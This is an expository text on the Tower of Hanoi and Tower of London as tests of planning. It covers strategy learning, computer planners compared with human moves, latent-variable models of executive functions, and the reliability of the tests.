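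Students who could describe more of the strategy solved more problems. The order of the problems made no difference to overall scores, although the researchers had expected a progression from short problems to long ones to help people see the puzzle's structure. They suggest that some people work out a good strategy early and others don't, whatever hints the test provides.

The evidence for that is indirect because the question came at the end. Solving many problems may have helped students describe a strategy, and general reasoning ability may raise both scores. But if the suggestion is right, part of a Tower of Hanoi score reflects whether a person happened to find a good method in the first few minutes.

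### Changing strategy along the way

The best-known record of such a discovery comes from one woman. Yuichiro Anzai and Simon published it in 1979, and VanLehn (1989), in *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*, later went through it line by line. She worked on the five-disk puzzle for about 90 minutes, talking as she went, and nobody taught her anything. On Anzai and Simon's analysis, she used four strategies in turn:

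- selective search, in which she considered only the disks that were free to move and avoided undoing recent moves;
- a goal-peg strategy, in which she aimed to get the largest disk to peg C, then the next largest, and so on;
- disk subgoaling, in which she worked back from a large disk through whatever blocked it ("3 will have to go to C first");
- pyramid subgoaling, in which she thought about moving whole stacks of disks.

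She gave up her first attempt after 11 moves, when she realized that her opening move was wrong. She started again with the opposite move and solved the puzzle. She then set herself the puzzle with one, two, three and four disks before returning to five. She solved it one last time only because the experimenter asked her to.

Apart from that first wrong move, every move she made was the best one available. She solved the five-disk puzzle perfectly three times with the same 31 moves, but the way she chose them changed. VanLehn therefore had to infer her learning from what she said and where she paused. He identified 11 occasions when she stopped working on the puzzle to improve her strategy. She was stuck on some of these occasions, but on others nothing had gone wrong. Her new rules then competed with the old ones and gradually replaced them.

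She may have kept improving because the experimenters had asked her to find a good procedure for solving the puzzle, not just a solution. People who take a tower test for a clinician may have less reason to change a method that works.

In *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, Ruiz and Newell (1989) compared her record with those of two other people. All three began with the same sort of guided trial and error, never moving a disk twice in a row and never sending it straight back. She and one of the others later switched to a recursive strategy. The third person completed the five-disk puzzle five times without switching, and looked ahead only six times.

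Ruiz and Newell thought that people switched because they noticed that a few stacked disks form a smaller tower, which can be treated as one object. Both people who switched had already been using small towers in their reasoning. The third person, who didn't switch, mentioned them only vaguely or when one was almost complete. Three people are too few to show that noticing towers causes the change, but the third shows that a person can solve the puzzle without understanding its structure.

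### Getting back to an old goal

Goal recursion works only if the solver can return to a goal after finishing the ones that interrupted it. Many computer models of problem solving included this ability by assumption. They stored goals in a stack, as in the table above, so the right goal was always available.

In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued that people have no such special store. In their model, a goal is an ordinary memory whose activation fades with time and fluctuates at random. The most active goal at any moment determines what the person does next. Old goals fade slowly, so they can interfere with the current one. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the expected activation of the strongest wrong goal. If the right goal's activation is above that level, the person usually follows it, but random fluctuation sometimes makes a wrong goal more active.

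Two predictions follow. The first is that people should pause when they set a new goal, because it takes time to make that goal stronger than the old ones. They shouldn't strengthen it for too long, though, because a very strong goal will interfere later, when they have moved on to something else. The second is that people need a cue to recall a goal they have put aside, because newer goals will be stronger by then. The cue has to be present both when they put the goal aside and when they return to it.

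In the three-disk puzzle, the solver sets aside the goal "disk 3 to C" before the first move and needs it again at the fourth. Disk 3 stays on peg A until then, so seeing it could serve as the cue for recalling the goal. A simulation that Altmann and Trafton built on these principles matched the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi.

If they are right, goal recursion and the perceptual strategies are less distinct in people than in theory. Simon's ideal solver could work through the goals without looking at the board, but a human solver probably looks at it partly for a reminder of what to do next, and may lose track without one.

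### Before the first move, or between moves?

Pre-planning means working out the whole solution before the first move. Interim planning means working it out in parts, between moves.

Louise Phillips and colleagues, like Owen's group, have tried to reduce how much people plan before they start. But according to Brancaccio and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the time after the first move people spend planning. They analysed the moves instead, using two statistical models of the Tower of London.

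Both models estimate which problems a person has mastered. In the pre-planning model, the chance of a correct move depends on whether the person has mastered the original problem, while in the interim-planning model it depends on whether they have mastered what is left of it.

Only people who have mastered part of a problem can show whether the pre-planning or the interim-planning model is better, because the models give the same predictions for everyone else. One example is someone who can't solve a certain three-move problem but could solve the two-move problem that remains after a correct first move. For illustration, we can assume they guess a correct move with probability 0.3 and make a correct move they know with probability 0.9. The pre-planning model treats all three moves as guesses, so the chance of a perfect solution is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. The interim-planning model treats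 only the first move as a guess, so the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 24%. For someone who has mastered the whole problem, both models give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

The pre-planning model was the better fit for people aged 14 and over, and the interim-planning model was the better fit for children aged four to eight. An analysis of response times supported this division. Brancaccio and colleagues had first tested their selection method on simulated people who each followed one model, and it picked the right model almost every time. Real people may do some of each, though, and the model that best fits a group doesn't necessarily describe everyone in it.

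The result agrees with earlier studies in which tower scores reached adult levels at about age 14. But it doesn't show that teenagers and adults plan ahead whenever they solve a puzzle. Tower of London testers usually ask people to plan ahead, and older participants may be better at following that instruction.

In *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023) asked 130 adults to form a full plan before the first move and told them after each problem whether they had found a shortest solution. Another 109 adults just solved the problems. Everyone got 39 problems, drawn from a set of 117 that needed between four and seven moves.

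| | Told to plan fully | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First moves that began a shortest solution | 62% | 46% |
| Extra moves per problem | 1.16 fewer | |
| Time before the first move | About 11 seconds longer | |

The people who had to plan fully did better, and the extra time they took suggests that the others had not been planning fully on their own. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from planning, because only the planning group got feedback. Knowing that a solution was too long may have made people more careful on the next problem.

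### Which planner do people resemble?

Zhang and colleagues then asked which of several computer planners came closest to what people did. Some planners, including breadth-first search, find a complete solution before they move. Others look a fixed number of moves ahead and choose the move that seems best, judging positions by how many balls are out of place. An adaptive planner searches until one first move looks clearly better than the next best, so it searches further when the choice is close.

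To compare first moves, the researchers used cross-entropy. If p(a) is the share of people who made move a, and q(a) is the probability that a planner gave to it, then

H = −Σ p(a) log q(a),

with the sum taken over all possible first moves. The score is low when a planner gives high probability to the moves people actually made.

The adaptive planner had the lowest (best) score in both groups. The second-best planner looked four moves ahead for people told to plan fully and three for the rest, which is consistent with the instruction making people look further ahead. Planners that find a complete solution did badly even for the people told to plan fully.

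The scoring may have exaggerated the difference. Most of the planners put nearly all their probability on one move, so they score very poorly when people split between two. A lookahead planner chooses at random between moves that look equally good, and some of its advantage could come from spreading its probability across those moves.

The results for thinking times were more mixed. The researchers tested whether people took longer on problems where a planner examined more positions. For people told to plan fully, the adaptive planner predicted the times best, but A*, a standard method that finds a complete solution, was close behind. For the others, how the balls were spread across the pegs at the start predicted the times better than any planner did. So a planner can predict which move people make without explaining how long they take, and nobody yet has a good account of how adults solve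 these problems when they aren't told to plan fully.

### What moves, pauses and words can show

A tester can't always tell a person's strategy from their moves. The woman in Anzai and Simon's study changed strategy several times without changing her moves, and on the ordinary three-disk puzzle, someone who plans makes the same moves as someone who follows the cycle rule. Mistakes and unusual starting positions reveal more. From the start with disk 1 on peg B, those two solvers' moves would differ within a couple of turns.

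Pauses can help distinguish between methods that produce identical moves. In the three-disk table, a solver using goal recursion sets three new goals before move 1 and two before move 5, but none before moves 2, 4 and 6. If setting a goal takes time, the longest pauses should come before moves 1 and 5. Someone following the cycle rule has no reason to pause there. Welsh and Huizinga cite an earlier study, by Welsh and others, in which errors and pauses followed the puzzle's recursive cycles.

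In *Modeling Human Sequential Decision-Making in the Tower of London*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data from the 239 people in the 2023 experiment. Their model assumes that a person plans some way ahead, carries out part of the plan, and then may plan again. It treats an unusually long pause as a sign of replanning. The model predicted 70% of people's moves correctly when it used the pauses and 65% when it didn't. Assuming that people always make a best move predicted about 54%.

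The improvement suggests that long pauses often mark new planning, though any single pause could have another cause. The study also found that how far people looked ahead depended more on the problem than on the person. This makes it harder to treat planning depth as a personal trait, although the researchers warn that such a simple puzzle leaves people little room to differ.

Asking people to explain what they are doing can change how they do it. Blech had 89 people solve Tower of Hanoi problems in silence, while thinking aloud, or while explaining each move before making it. Explaining made people slower. It also seemed to reduce the number of moves needed by people who already knew the puzzle and increase the number needed by beginners. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but neither effect was significant on its own, so their sizes are uncertain. Blech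 also cites a review of 94 studies in which voicing thoughts had no effect on performance, but having to describe or explain them did. Researchers who want to observe a strategy should therefore ask people to say what they are thinking, without asking them to justify it.

Researchers can disagree about how someone solved the puzzle even when they have a good spoken record. VanLehn found gradual learning in the words of Anzai and Simon's solver, while Ruiz and Newell saw recursion appear suddenly, within a single move. Anzai and Simon thought the largest disks guided her second attempt, but Guimberteau (2003) argues in *Developing Problem Solving Competence* that for much of it she was trying to empty the starting peg from the top, and learned to focus on the largest disk only as a result. Both accounts predict nearly all the moves she made. Choosing between them would require a position where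 they predict different moves, and she never reached one after her first mistake.

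## What else does a tower score measure?

A tower score reflects more than planning, even when the tester knows which strategy a person used. Anyone who solves a tower puzzle also has to see the board, remember the rules, picture where the pieces will go and resist moves that look right but aren't. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions and Their Contributions*, call this the task impurity problem and credit the neuropsychologist Paul Burgess, among others, with describing it. Executive functions control other mental processes, so a tester can observe them only in a task that also uses those processes, and the score on any such task reflects both.

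Miyake and colleagues met an extreme case in their own study. One of their tests, the Stroop task, is meant to show how well people hold back the habit of reading. They name the colour of the ink in which a word appears while ignoring the word, which may name a different colour. One participant had great difficulty with the task because they were colour-blind, and the researchers had to leave them out. A tester who didn't know about the colour-blindness might have recorded a severe loss of self-control.

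### Two people with the same score

A simple way to picture the problem is to write a tower score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × planning + w₂ × working memory + w₃ × inhibition + w₄ × spatial skill + error

Inhibition here means holding back a habitual or tempting response. Each weight is how much the score rises when that ability rises by one point and the others stay the same. The error term covers luck, lapses of attention and anything else that would differ if the person took the test again.

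The table uses invented numbers for two people, Ana and Ben, and sets the error to zero for both.

| | Weight | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.4 | 80 | 40 |
| Working memory | 0.2 | 50 | 60 |
| Inhibition | 0.3 | 40 | 80 |
| Spatial skill | 0.1 | 60 | 80 |
| Tower score | | 60 | 60 |

Ana plans twice as well as Ben, and Ben is twice as good at resisting a tempting move, but they get the same score. If the tester switched to problems with fewer tempting wrong moves, the weight for planning might rise to 0.6 and the weight for inhibition fall to 0.1. Ana would then score 68 and Ben 52, although their abilities had not changed.

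The weights also depend on how a person solves the puzzle. For someone who follows the smallest-disk rule on the Tower of Hanoi, the weight for planning is close to zero.

Real abilities probably don't combine by simple addition. In a sum, a strength in one ability can always make up for a weakness in another, but a person who keeps forgetting the goal may get no benefit from planning well. Even if the abilities were simply added, nobody could work out four of them from one score. More tower problems of the same kind wouldn't help much, because each would mix the abilities in roughly the same way. A researcher needs other tasks that each share one ability with the tower and otherwise differ from it.

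### Nine simple tasks and one tower

Miyake and colleagues tried this with 137 students. They picked three executive functions that they considered simpler and easier to define than planning: shifting between tasks, updating working memory, and inhibition. They measured each with three tasks that looked quite different. The last column of the table shows how strongly each task correlated with the students' Tower of Hanoi scores. A positive number means that people who did better on the task also tended to do better on the tower.

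| Function | Task | What the person did | Correlation with Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Plus–minus | Alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3 | 0.08 |
| Shifting | Number–letter | Switched between judging a number odd or even and judging a letter a vowel or consonant | 0.10 |
| Shifting | Local–global | Switched between a large shape and the small shapes that formed it | −0.09 |
| Updating | Keep track | Remembered the latest word in each of several categories | 0.13 |
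| Updating | Tone monitoring | Responded to every fourth tone of each pitch | 0.18 |
| Updating | Letter memory | Recalled the last four letters of a list | 0.14 |
| Inhibition | Antisaccade | Looked away from a flash to catch a briefly shown arrow | 0.21 |
| Inhibition | Stop-signal | Held back a response when a tone sounded | 0.08 |
| Inhibition | Stroop | Named the ink colour of a word | 0.17 |

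For the tower test, the students studied the goal on paper for as long as they liked, then saw the starting position on a computer screen. They solved two four-disk problems that each needed at least 15 moves, and their score was the total number of moves. The lowest possible score was 30, the average was 46, and the worst was 86. An equipment fault lost one student's result.

No single task correlates with the Tower of Hanoi at more than 0.21, but these correlations may understate how closely the tower is related to the three functions. Each correlation is between two scores that also reflect other abilities, and unreliable scores weaken it further.

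### What three tasks have in common

Each simple task also measures abilities other than the one it is meant to test. To deal with this, Miyake and colleagues estimated latent variables, which are factors inferred from what several different tasks have in common. For example, they estimated inhibition from the overlap among three inhibition tasks.

First put all the scores on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then write each score as

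x₁ = λ₁F + u₁,

where F is the person's inhibition and λ₁, the loading, is how strongly the task depends on it. Everything else that affects the task goes into u₁. For the Stroop task that would include colour vision and speed of speech, and for the stop-signal task it would include hearing the tone.

Colour vision has no obvious connection with hearing a tone. If the leftover parts really are unrelated, they can't make two tasks correlate, and only F can. The correlation between two tasks is then the product of their loadings, r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂. Three tasks give three correlations, which is just enough to find three loadings:

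λ₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃).

Among the students, the antisaccade task correlated at 0.19 with the stop-signal task and 0.20 with the Stroop task, and those two correlated at 0.18. The antisaccade task's loading on a shared inhibition factor is therefore √(0.19 × 0.20 / 0.18), or about 0.46. The same method gives 0.41 for the stop-signal task and 0.44 for the Stroop task. The square of 0.46 is about 0.21, so inhibition accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people on the antisaccade task. The rest of the variation is specific to the task or is error.

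If the tower shares nothing but inhibition with these tasks, its correlation with each task equals that task's loading multiplied by the tower's link to inhibition. Dividing the tower's correlations of 0.21, 0.08 and 0.17 by the loadings gives estimates of 0.46, 0.19 and 0.39 for that link. They average about 0.35, well above any of the correlations in the table, but they vary a good deal, so the estimate is rough.

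The calculation uses correlations across a group, so it can indicate what a test measures in general but not why a particular patient failed. It also removes task-specific influences only from the nine simple tasks. The tower score is still a single score that includes influences specific to the tower task.

### Which functions predicted the Tower of Hanoi?

Miyake and colleagues compared several models, each fitted to all nine tasks and the tower together. In the table, a function's coefficient is the expected change in the tower score, in standard deviations, when that function rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The chi-squared statistic (χ²) measures the mismatch between the relationships a model predicts and those in the data, so a lower value means a better fit.

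| Model | Shifting | Updating | Inhibition | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three functions affect the tower | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 24.10 |
| Only inhibition does | | | 0.37 | 24.78 |
| None of them does | | | | 34.87 |

Adding links to a model never makes its best fit worse, so the researchers tested whether the extra links improved the fit by more than chance would. Removing shifting and updating raised the mismatch by only 0.68, which chance could easily explain. Removing inhibition as well raised it by a further 10.09, which chance would rarely produce. Models with only shifting or only updating fit worse than the one with only inhibition, so the researchers chose the inhibition model.

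The researchers had predicted this result. They let the students choose their own strategy, as clinicians usually do, and expected most of them to pick whichever move made the board look most like the goal. They call this a perceptual strategy, but it is cruder than Simon's perceptual strategies. A person using it has to resist the tempting move at every goal-subgoal conflict.

The students' mistakes fit the prediction. Along the shortest solutions, 26% of the moves took a disk in the opposite direction from its final peg, but 55% of the students' first errors came at these moves. Similarly, 33% of the moves put a disk on a peg it would later have to leave to make room, and 68% of the first errors came at these moves. The two groups of moves overlap.

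As with the frontal patients, errors at these points don't by themselves favour inhibition over memory or foresight. The link with the inhibition tasks is some evidence for inhibition over foresight, because looking away from a flash doesn't require thinking several moves ahead.

Miyake and colleagues went beyond their data when they concluded that the Tower of Hanoi, given in the usual way, shouldn't count as a planning task. Inhibition accounted for about 14% of the differences in tower scores (0.37 squared), and error and everything else accounted for the other 86%. The study also had no separate measure of planning, so its models couldn't show any contribution from planning.

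The researchers qualified their conclusion. They suggested that tower performance might depend less on inhibition and more on updating if people used goal recursion, which requires them to keep a list of unfinished goals, but they didn't test this.

### Memory and reasoning

The small role of updating may also be partly due to the tasks used to measure it. A tower solver mostly needs to remember positions, but in all three updating tasks the students kept track of words, tones or letters rather than positions. Even a standard test of working memory in the same study, in which students checked sums while memorising words, correlated at only 0.04 with the tower.

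The Tower of London still seems to rely quite heavily on spatial skill, despite Shallice's efforts to reduce this. D'Antuono, La Torre and colleagues (2017), in *Role of working memory, inhibition, and fluid intelligence in the performance*, tested 830 healthy people aged 18 to 71. Visuospatial working memory, which holds shapes and positions, helped to predict their scores, but verbal working memory did not. *Visuospatial and verbal working memory in the five disc Tower of London* reports the same pattern on a harder version with five disks.

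The other ability that predicted scores in the large study was fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Testers often measure it with Raven's matrices, in which a person works out which shape completes a pattern.

In *Working memory, inhibition, and fluid intelligence as predictors of performance* (2004), Zook, Davalos and colleagues gave both tower tests to 85 students. Working memory, inhibition and fluid intelligence all helped predict Tower of Hanoi scores, and working memory and inhibition still did after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Only fluid intelligence predicted Tower of London scores.

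Differences in sample size may explain part of the disagreement over memory. With 85 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant, while with 830 people about 0.07 is enough. Zook and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect of memory on the Tower of London.

The evidence on inhibition is also mixed. Marilyn Welsh and colleagues reported in 1999 that inhibition and visuospatial working memory were important for finding the shortest solutions on the Tower of London. D'Antuono and colleagues tested far more people and found that Stroop scores didn't predict performance. But a single Stroop score is a poor measure of inhibition in general, so their result mainly shows that whatever the Stroop task measures matters little for this puzzle.

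A tower score can correlate with fluid intelligence and still measure planning. Solving a hard matrix problem may also require a person to set subgoals and return to them, in which case the two tests correlate partly because both involve planning.

One small study suggests that tower scores measure something besides memory and reasoning. *Planning abilities and chess* (2006) compared 25 chess players with 25 people who didn't play. The chess players did better on the Tower of London, especially on the difficult problems, although the groups didn't differ in fluid intelligence or in the two kinds of working memory tested. Practice at calculating many moves ahead could explain the difference. The chess players also took longer, especially on problems they got wrong, so they may have been more willing to keep thinking. With 25 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate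 difference in intelligence.

### How solid are the factors?

This reasoning assumes that inhibition, updating and shifting are real and distinct abilities. In the 2000 study, the correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, so they overlapped without being identical. Updating and inhibition were the least clearly separated. The confidence interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96, and a model that treated them as one ability fitted the data only slightly worse than the model with three abilities.

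Naomi Friedman and Akira Miyake later changed the model. They estimated one general factor from all nine tasks, then checked whether the tasks of each type had anything else in common. The updating tasks did, and so did the shifting tasks, but the inhibition tasks did not. In their view, people who are good at inhibition are good at keeping a goal active and using it to guide what they do, and all executive tasks need that ability.

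If inhibition depends on keeping a goal active, then failing to hold back a tempting move in the Tower of Hanoi may be the same process as the fading memory that Goel, Pullara and Grafman proposed for their patients.

Other researchers doubt that the models are reliable. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, reviewed latent-variable studies of 46 samples with 9,756 people in total. To test whether a model that fitted once would fit again in a repeat study with similar people, they simulated 5,000 samples from 21 of the published sets of correlations and fitted seven competing models to them.

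No model consistently met the usual standards of fit. For adults, the later kind, with a general factor and two specific ones, did best, but it met them only 41–42% of the time on average. For children and adolescents, a single factor did best, at 32–36%. Karr and colleagues suspect that many of the original studies were too small and that journals tended to publish models that happened to fit. Rosales, Wong and Looney also question the three-factor model in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* (2023). They prefer network models, which describe how tasks relate to one another without assuming a hidden ability behind them.

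Inhibition has the weakest support as a single ability. *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?*, by Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues, reviews studies in which different inhibition tasks barely correlate. When researchers do find an inhibition factor, one or two tasks often account for most of it, so the factor mainly reflects performance on those tasks. The evidence for shifting is much stronger, because different measures of how much switching between tasks impairs performance do correlate.

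Another weakness of latent variables is that they remove only what the tasks don't share, and tasks can share things the researcher didn't intend. Every updating task, for example, requires people to hold information in memory as well as replace it. Rey-Mermet and colleagues describe a study that compared memory tasks with and without updating and found that only a small part of what the updating tasks shared reflected updating itself. The general factor may have the same problem. According to *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*, it reflects only how quickly people take information in.

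The figure of 0.37 is therefore less certain than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi did share something with three tasks that require people to hold back a response, but researchers still disagree about whether it was inhibition, goal maintenance or speed.

### Is planning a separate ability?

Many psychologists now treat planning as a combination of simpler functions. Diamond describes it as a higher-order function built from inhibition, working memory and mental flexibility. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* argues that researchers split executive functions too finely when they treat planning tasks and verbal fluency tasks as measures of separate abilities. Karr and colleagues cite a review that found 68 labels for executive functions in the literature and could reduce them to 18 by merging overlapping ones.

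Planning could be like parallel parking, which requires eyesight, steering and a sense of distance. Few people would look for a separate parking faculty in the brain, but some people park much better than others, and a parking test is a sensible way to find out who can park. A planning test might likewise be useful even if its score doesn't measure a single ability.

However, a person can have each of the component skills and still be unable to combine them. The woman whom Penfield and Evans described could cook each dish but couldn't organise a dinner. If coordinating several steps is a separate skill, it might be the one that should be called planning. Miyake and colleagues allowed for the possibility of such a skill. They had students trace mazes and produce words at the same time, and none of their three functions predicted how well the students did both together.

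Nobody has yet explained enough of the differences in people's tower scores to settle whether the tests measure a separate planning ability. If simpler functions explained nearly all of those differences, apart from error, a separate planning ability would have little left to explain. But the best single predictor in the 2000 study explained only 14%, and the rest could be planning, strategy, spatial memory or noise.

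A more direct test would study planning the way Miyake and colleagues studied inhibition, using at least three tasks that require planning but have little else in common. Researchers would then check whether scores on those tasks correlate more than memory, inhibition and reasoning can explain. The Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London would make a poor pair for this test. In both, people have to picture pieces moving between three pegs, so a correlation between them might come from spatial memory rather than planning.

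## Do different tower tests agree with one another?

Scores on the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London are only modestly correlated, though two tests of the same ability should rank people in roughly the same order. In 1997, Humes, Welsh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, a survey of expert opinion on tests, still gives that figure for both tests. Scores on one therefore predict only about 14% (0.37 squared) of the variation in scores on the other. A clinician who swapped one test for the other could easily reach a different conclusion about the same person.

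Tower tests do better at telling groups apart. A 2009 meta-analysis by Sullivan, Riccio and Castillo, summarised in *A novel index to measure pre-planning in the Tower of London task* (Schumacher, Rahm and colleagues, 2025), pooled comparisons between healthy people and people with various neurological or psychiatric conditions. For the share of problems solved in the minimum number of moves, the groups differed by an average of 1.43 standard deviations across 24 comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap puts the average patient below about 92% of healthy people. For thinking time before the first move, the average gap was 1.02 standard deviations across 37 comparisons. These averages don't show whether the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London would pick out the same patients.

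The low correlation could mean that the towers draw on different abilities, as Zook and colleagues' results suggested. But testers have also tended to give the two puzzles under different rules and with differently structured problems. When studies gave adults both towers in the same way, with similar problems, the correlation was higher. Among 29 preschool children, scores on the two towers correlated strongly, although how strongly depended on the rule for ending the test.

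### Two problems with five moves each

Most testers grade London problems by the minimum number of moves, so all five-move problems count as equally hard. In both problems below, the goal is to have red at the bottom of the tall peg, green on top of red, and blue on the middle peg. Problem A starts with green and blue on the tall peg (blue on top) and red on the middle peg. Problem B starts with blue and red on the tall peg (red on top) and green on the middle peg.

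| Move | Problem A | Ball now in its final place? | Problem B | Ball now in its final place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red to short peg | No | Red to middle peg | No |
| 2 | Blue to middle peg | Yes | Blue to short peg | No |
| 3 | Green to middle peg | No | Red to tall peg | Yes |
| 4 | Red to tall peg | Yes | Green to tall peg | Yes |
| 5 | Green to tall peg | Yes | Blue to middle peg | Yes |

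Both problems start with two balls on the tall peg and one on the middle peg, none of them in its final place. Each has only one five-move solution. Both solutions include two intermediate moves, which are necessary but don't put a ball in its final place. Ward and Allport used the idea of intermediate moves in 1997 to analyse a five-disk version, where errors and preparation times rose with the number of separate runs of these moves between the same pegs.

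A and B differ in when the intermediate moves come. Search depth is the number of intermediate moves before the first ball reaches its final place, so A has a depth of one and B a depth of two. In B, the solver has to make two moves with no visible progress before the last three put each ball where it belongs. Someone who begins B by moving red to the short peg, which is the right first move in A, will need at least six moves.

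McKinlay, Kaller and colleagues (2008), in *Planning in Parkinson's disease*, gave problems of both kinds to 30 people with Parkinson's disease and 30 healthy people of similar age. Search depth clearly affected accuracy, even though every problem needed five moves. It still did when they compared only problems whose goals, like the one above, had two balls on one peg and one on another.

An extra move, however, doesn't always make a problem harder. In another part of the experiment, every goal had all three balls on one peg. Healthy people solved 92% of the four-move problems and 94% of the five-move ones, and patients solved 93% and 91%. With scores this close to perfect, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in difficulty.

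### Which ball goes first, and how many routes work

Goals also differ in how clearly they show which ball must be placed first. A goal with two balls on one peg and one on another, for example, shows only part of the order. Parkinson's patients had trouble when the order was unclear, while healthy people's accuracy did not change significantly. The evidence for this group difference was fairly weak (p = 0.034). If the difference is real, one London test could find a planning deficit in Parkinson's disease and another could miss it, just because the first had more goals with balls spread across the pegs.

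Problems also differ in how many shortest solutions they have. Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville (2009), in *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, counted 1,296 possible pairs of starting and goal positions, which need zero to eight moves and have one to eight shortest solutions. When several first moves begin a shortest solution, a person who guesses is more likely to pick one of them. In one analysis, the difficulty of London problems depended on the number of moves, the number of solution paths, and the arrangement of the balls at the start and at the goal.

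A problem's structure seems to matter more than the look of the apparatus. *What is in a name* (Unterrainer, Rahm and colleagues, 2005) compared the original London test with a version with three pegs of equal height. The 31 participants performed about equally well on both when the problems had the same structure. *The Tower of London Spatial Problem-Solving Task* (Berg and Byrd, 2002) had already listed structure among the issues that researchers had neglected, along with the effects of departing from Shallice's original and the variety of possible scores.

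Even a full description of a problem isn't enough to predict how hard a particular person will find it. Koppenol-Gonzalez Marin, Bouwmeester and Boonstra (2010), in *Understanding planning ability measured by the tower of London*, found four groups who used different strategies and planned for different lengths of time before moving. The features of a problem affected the groups differently. The groups also differed in average planning performance, but not significantly in inhibition or spatial working memory. Albrecht, Brüssow and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Cognitive Model for an In-Depth Analysis*, built a computer model of people's thinking times on three-move problems, which also needed different strategies for different arrangements of the balls.

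### How consistent are the scores?

Two tests can't agree closely if each gives inconsistent scores. *Assessing Planning Ability Across the Adult Life Span* (Unterrainer, Rahm and colleagues, 2019) reports that Humes and colleagues found an internal consistency of only 0.25 for the 12 problems in Shallice's original test. People who solved one problem were only slightly more likely than others to solve the rest. The range of 0.33 to 0.60 given earlier comes from a 2017 study by Michalec and colleagues, which compared four ways of scoring the same 12 problems.

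The Tower of Hanoi has also had problems with reliability. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* lists an internal consistency of 0.37 for the original version and between 0.40 and 0.77 for a revised one. When researchers gave 45 children the puzzle twice, 30 to 40 days apart, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.5.

Köstering and colleagues reported the retest correlation of 0.739 for the London test in *Test-retest reliability of the Tower of London Planning Task (TOL-F)* (2015). They used a newer version of the test, developed in Freiburg, and analysed fewer than 30 people. Later researchers gave the same version to 179 young adults, again a week apart. Scores correlated at 0.71 for people who got identical problems both times, but at only 0.56 for people who got the same problems with the ball colours swapped, as in Köstering and colleagues' study. At 0.56, scores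 from one session predict only about 31% of the variation in the other. The larger study gives the safer estimate, although the margin of error around 0.56 still runs from 0.40 to 0.68.

### Why practice spoils a test of novelty

In Norman and Shallice's theory, people need the supervisory system when they have no routine for a task. They start to develop one during the first session of a tower test. By the second session, they may remember particular solutions, know which mistakes to avoid, or have found a better strategy. The second session may therefore measure something different from the first.

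Swapping the colours makes it harder to reuse a remembered solution, but people can still use what they learned about the task in general. In the study of 179 people, accuracy rose by about 1.5 problems out of 24 between sessions. The improvement was not significantly smaller for those who got different colours, so most of it probably came from learning how to do the task.

Practice would not change the ranking if it helped everyone equally. Suppose three people solve 12, 15 and 18 problems in the first session and 14, 17 and 20 in the second. The correlation between sessions is perfect, even though everyone's score changed. Researchers therefore also report absolute agreement, which falls when scores shift even if the order stays the same. Köstering and colleagues found an absolute agreement of 0.69, and the larger study found 0.61 with identical problems and 0.50 with swapped colours. The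 ordinary correlation usually falls when some people improve more than others, for instance because only some discover a good strategy between sessions.

A clinician who tests a patient before and after treatment has to allow for both effects. A gain of one or two problems could come from practice alone.

Practice can also change how people solve problems within a single session. Fimbel and colleagues gave 30 young adults 35 problems in order of length, from two moves to eight. Solution times rose steeply up to five moves but did not rise significantly from five to eight. A search program that remembers only its current route would need about 32 times as many steps for eight moves as for five. The participants' hand movements were about 25% faster by the end, too little to explain the result. Fimbel and colleagues concluded that people began by exploring systematically and then developed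 more efficient strategies. Because the long problems always came last, the times for those problems reflect both their difficulty and how much the participants had already learned.

### How inconsistent scores hide agreement

Suppose two tests measure closely related abilities, and a perfect measurement of each would give a correlation of 0.8. Real scores also contain error, which is unrelated between the tests and therefore weakens the correlation. Reliability can be read as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and the attenuation formula uses it to show how much weaker the correlation will be:

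observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If two tower tests have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.44. A researcher who ignored measurement error might conclude that the tests measure mostly different things.

By this formula, if the London test has a reliability of 0.25, it can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than √0.25, or 0.5. The correlation of 0.37 between the towers would then imply a true correlation of 0.37 / 0.5, or 0.74, even if the Hanoi scores contained no error. If the Hanoi had a reliability of 0.5, the same calculation would give about 1.05, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

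An impossible answer suggests that the inputs are too uncertain to support the correction. Internal consistency often understates reliability, and estimates from one group may not apply to another. So the correlation of 0.37 is poor evidence that the towers measure different abilities, but the correction doesn't establish that they measure the same one. A better comparison would give the same people reliable versions of both tests under the same rules.

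### The reliability paradox

A test can separate patients from healthy people and still rank individuals badly. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) described a similar problem in laboratory tasks. Some of the effects that psychologists reproduce most easily, such as the slowing in the Stroop task, give unreliable scores for individuals.

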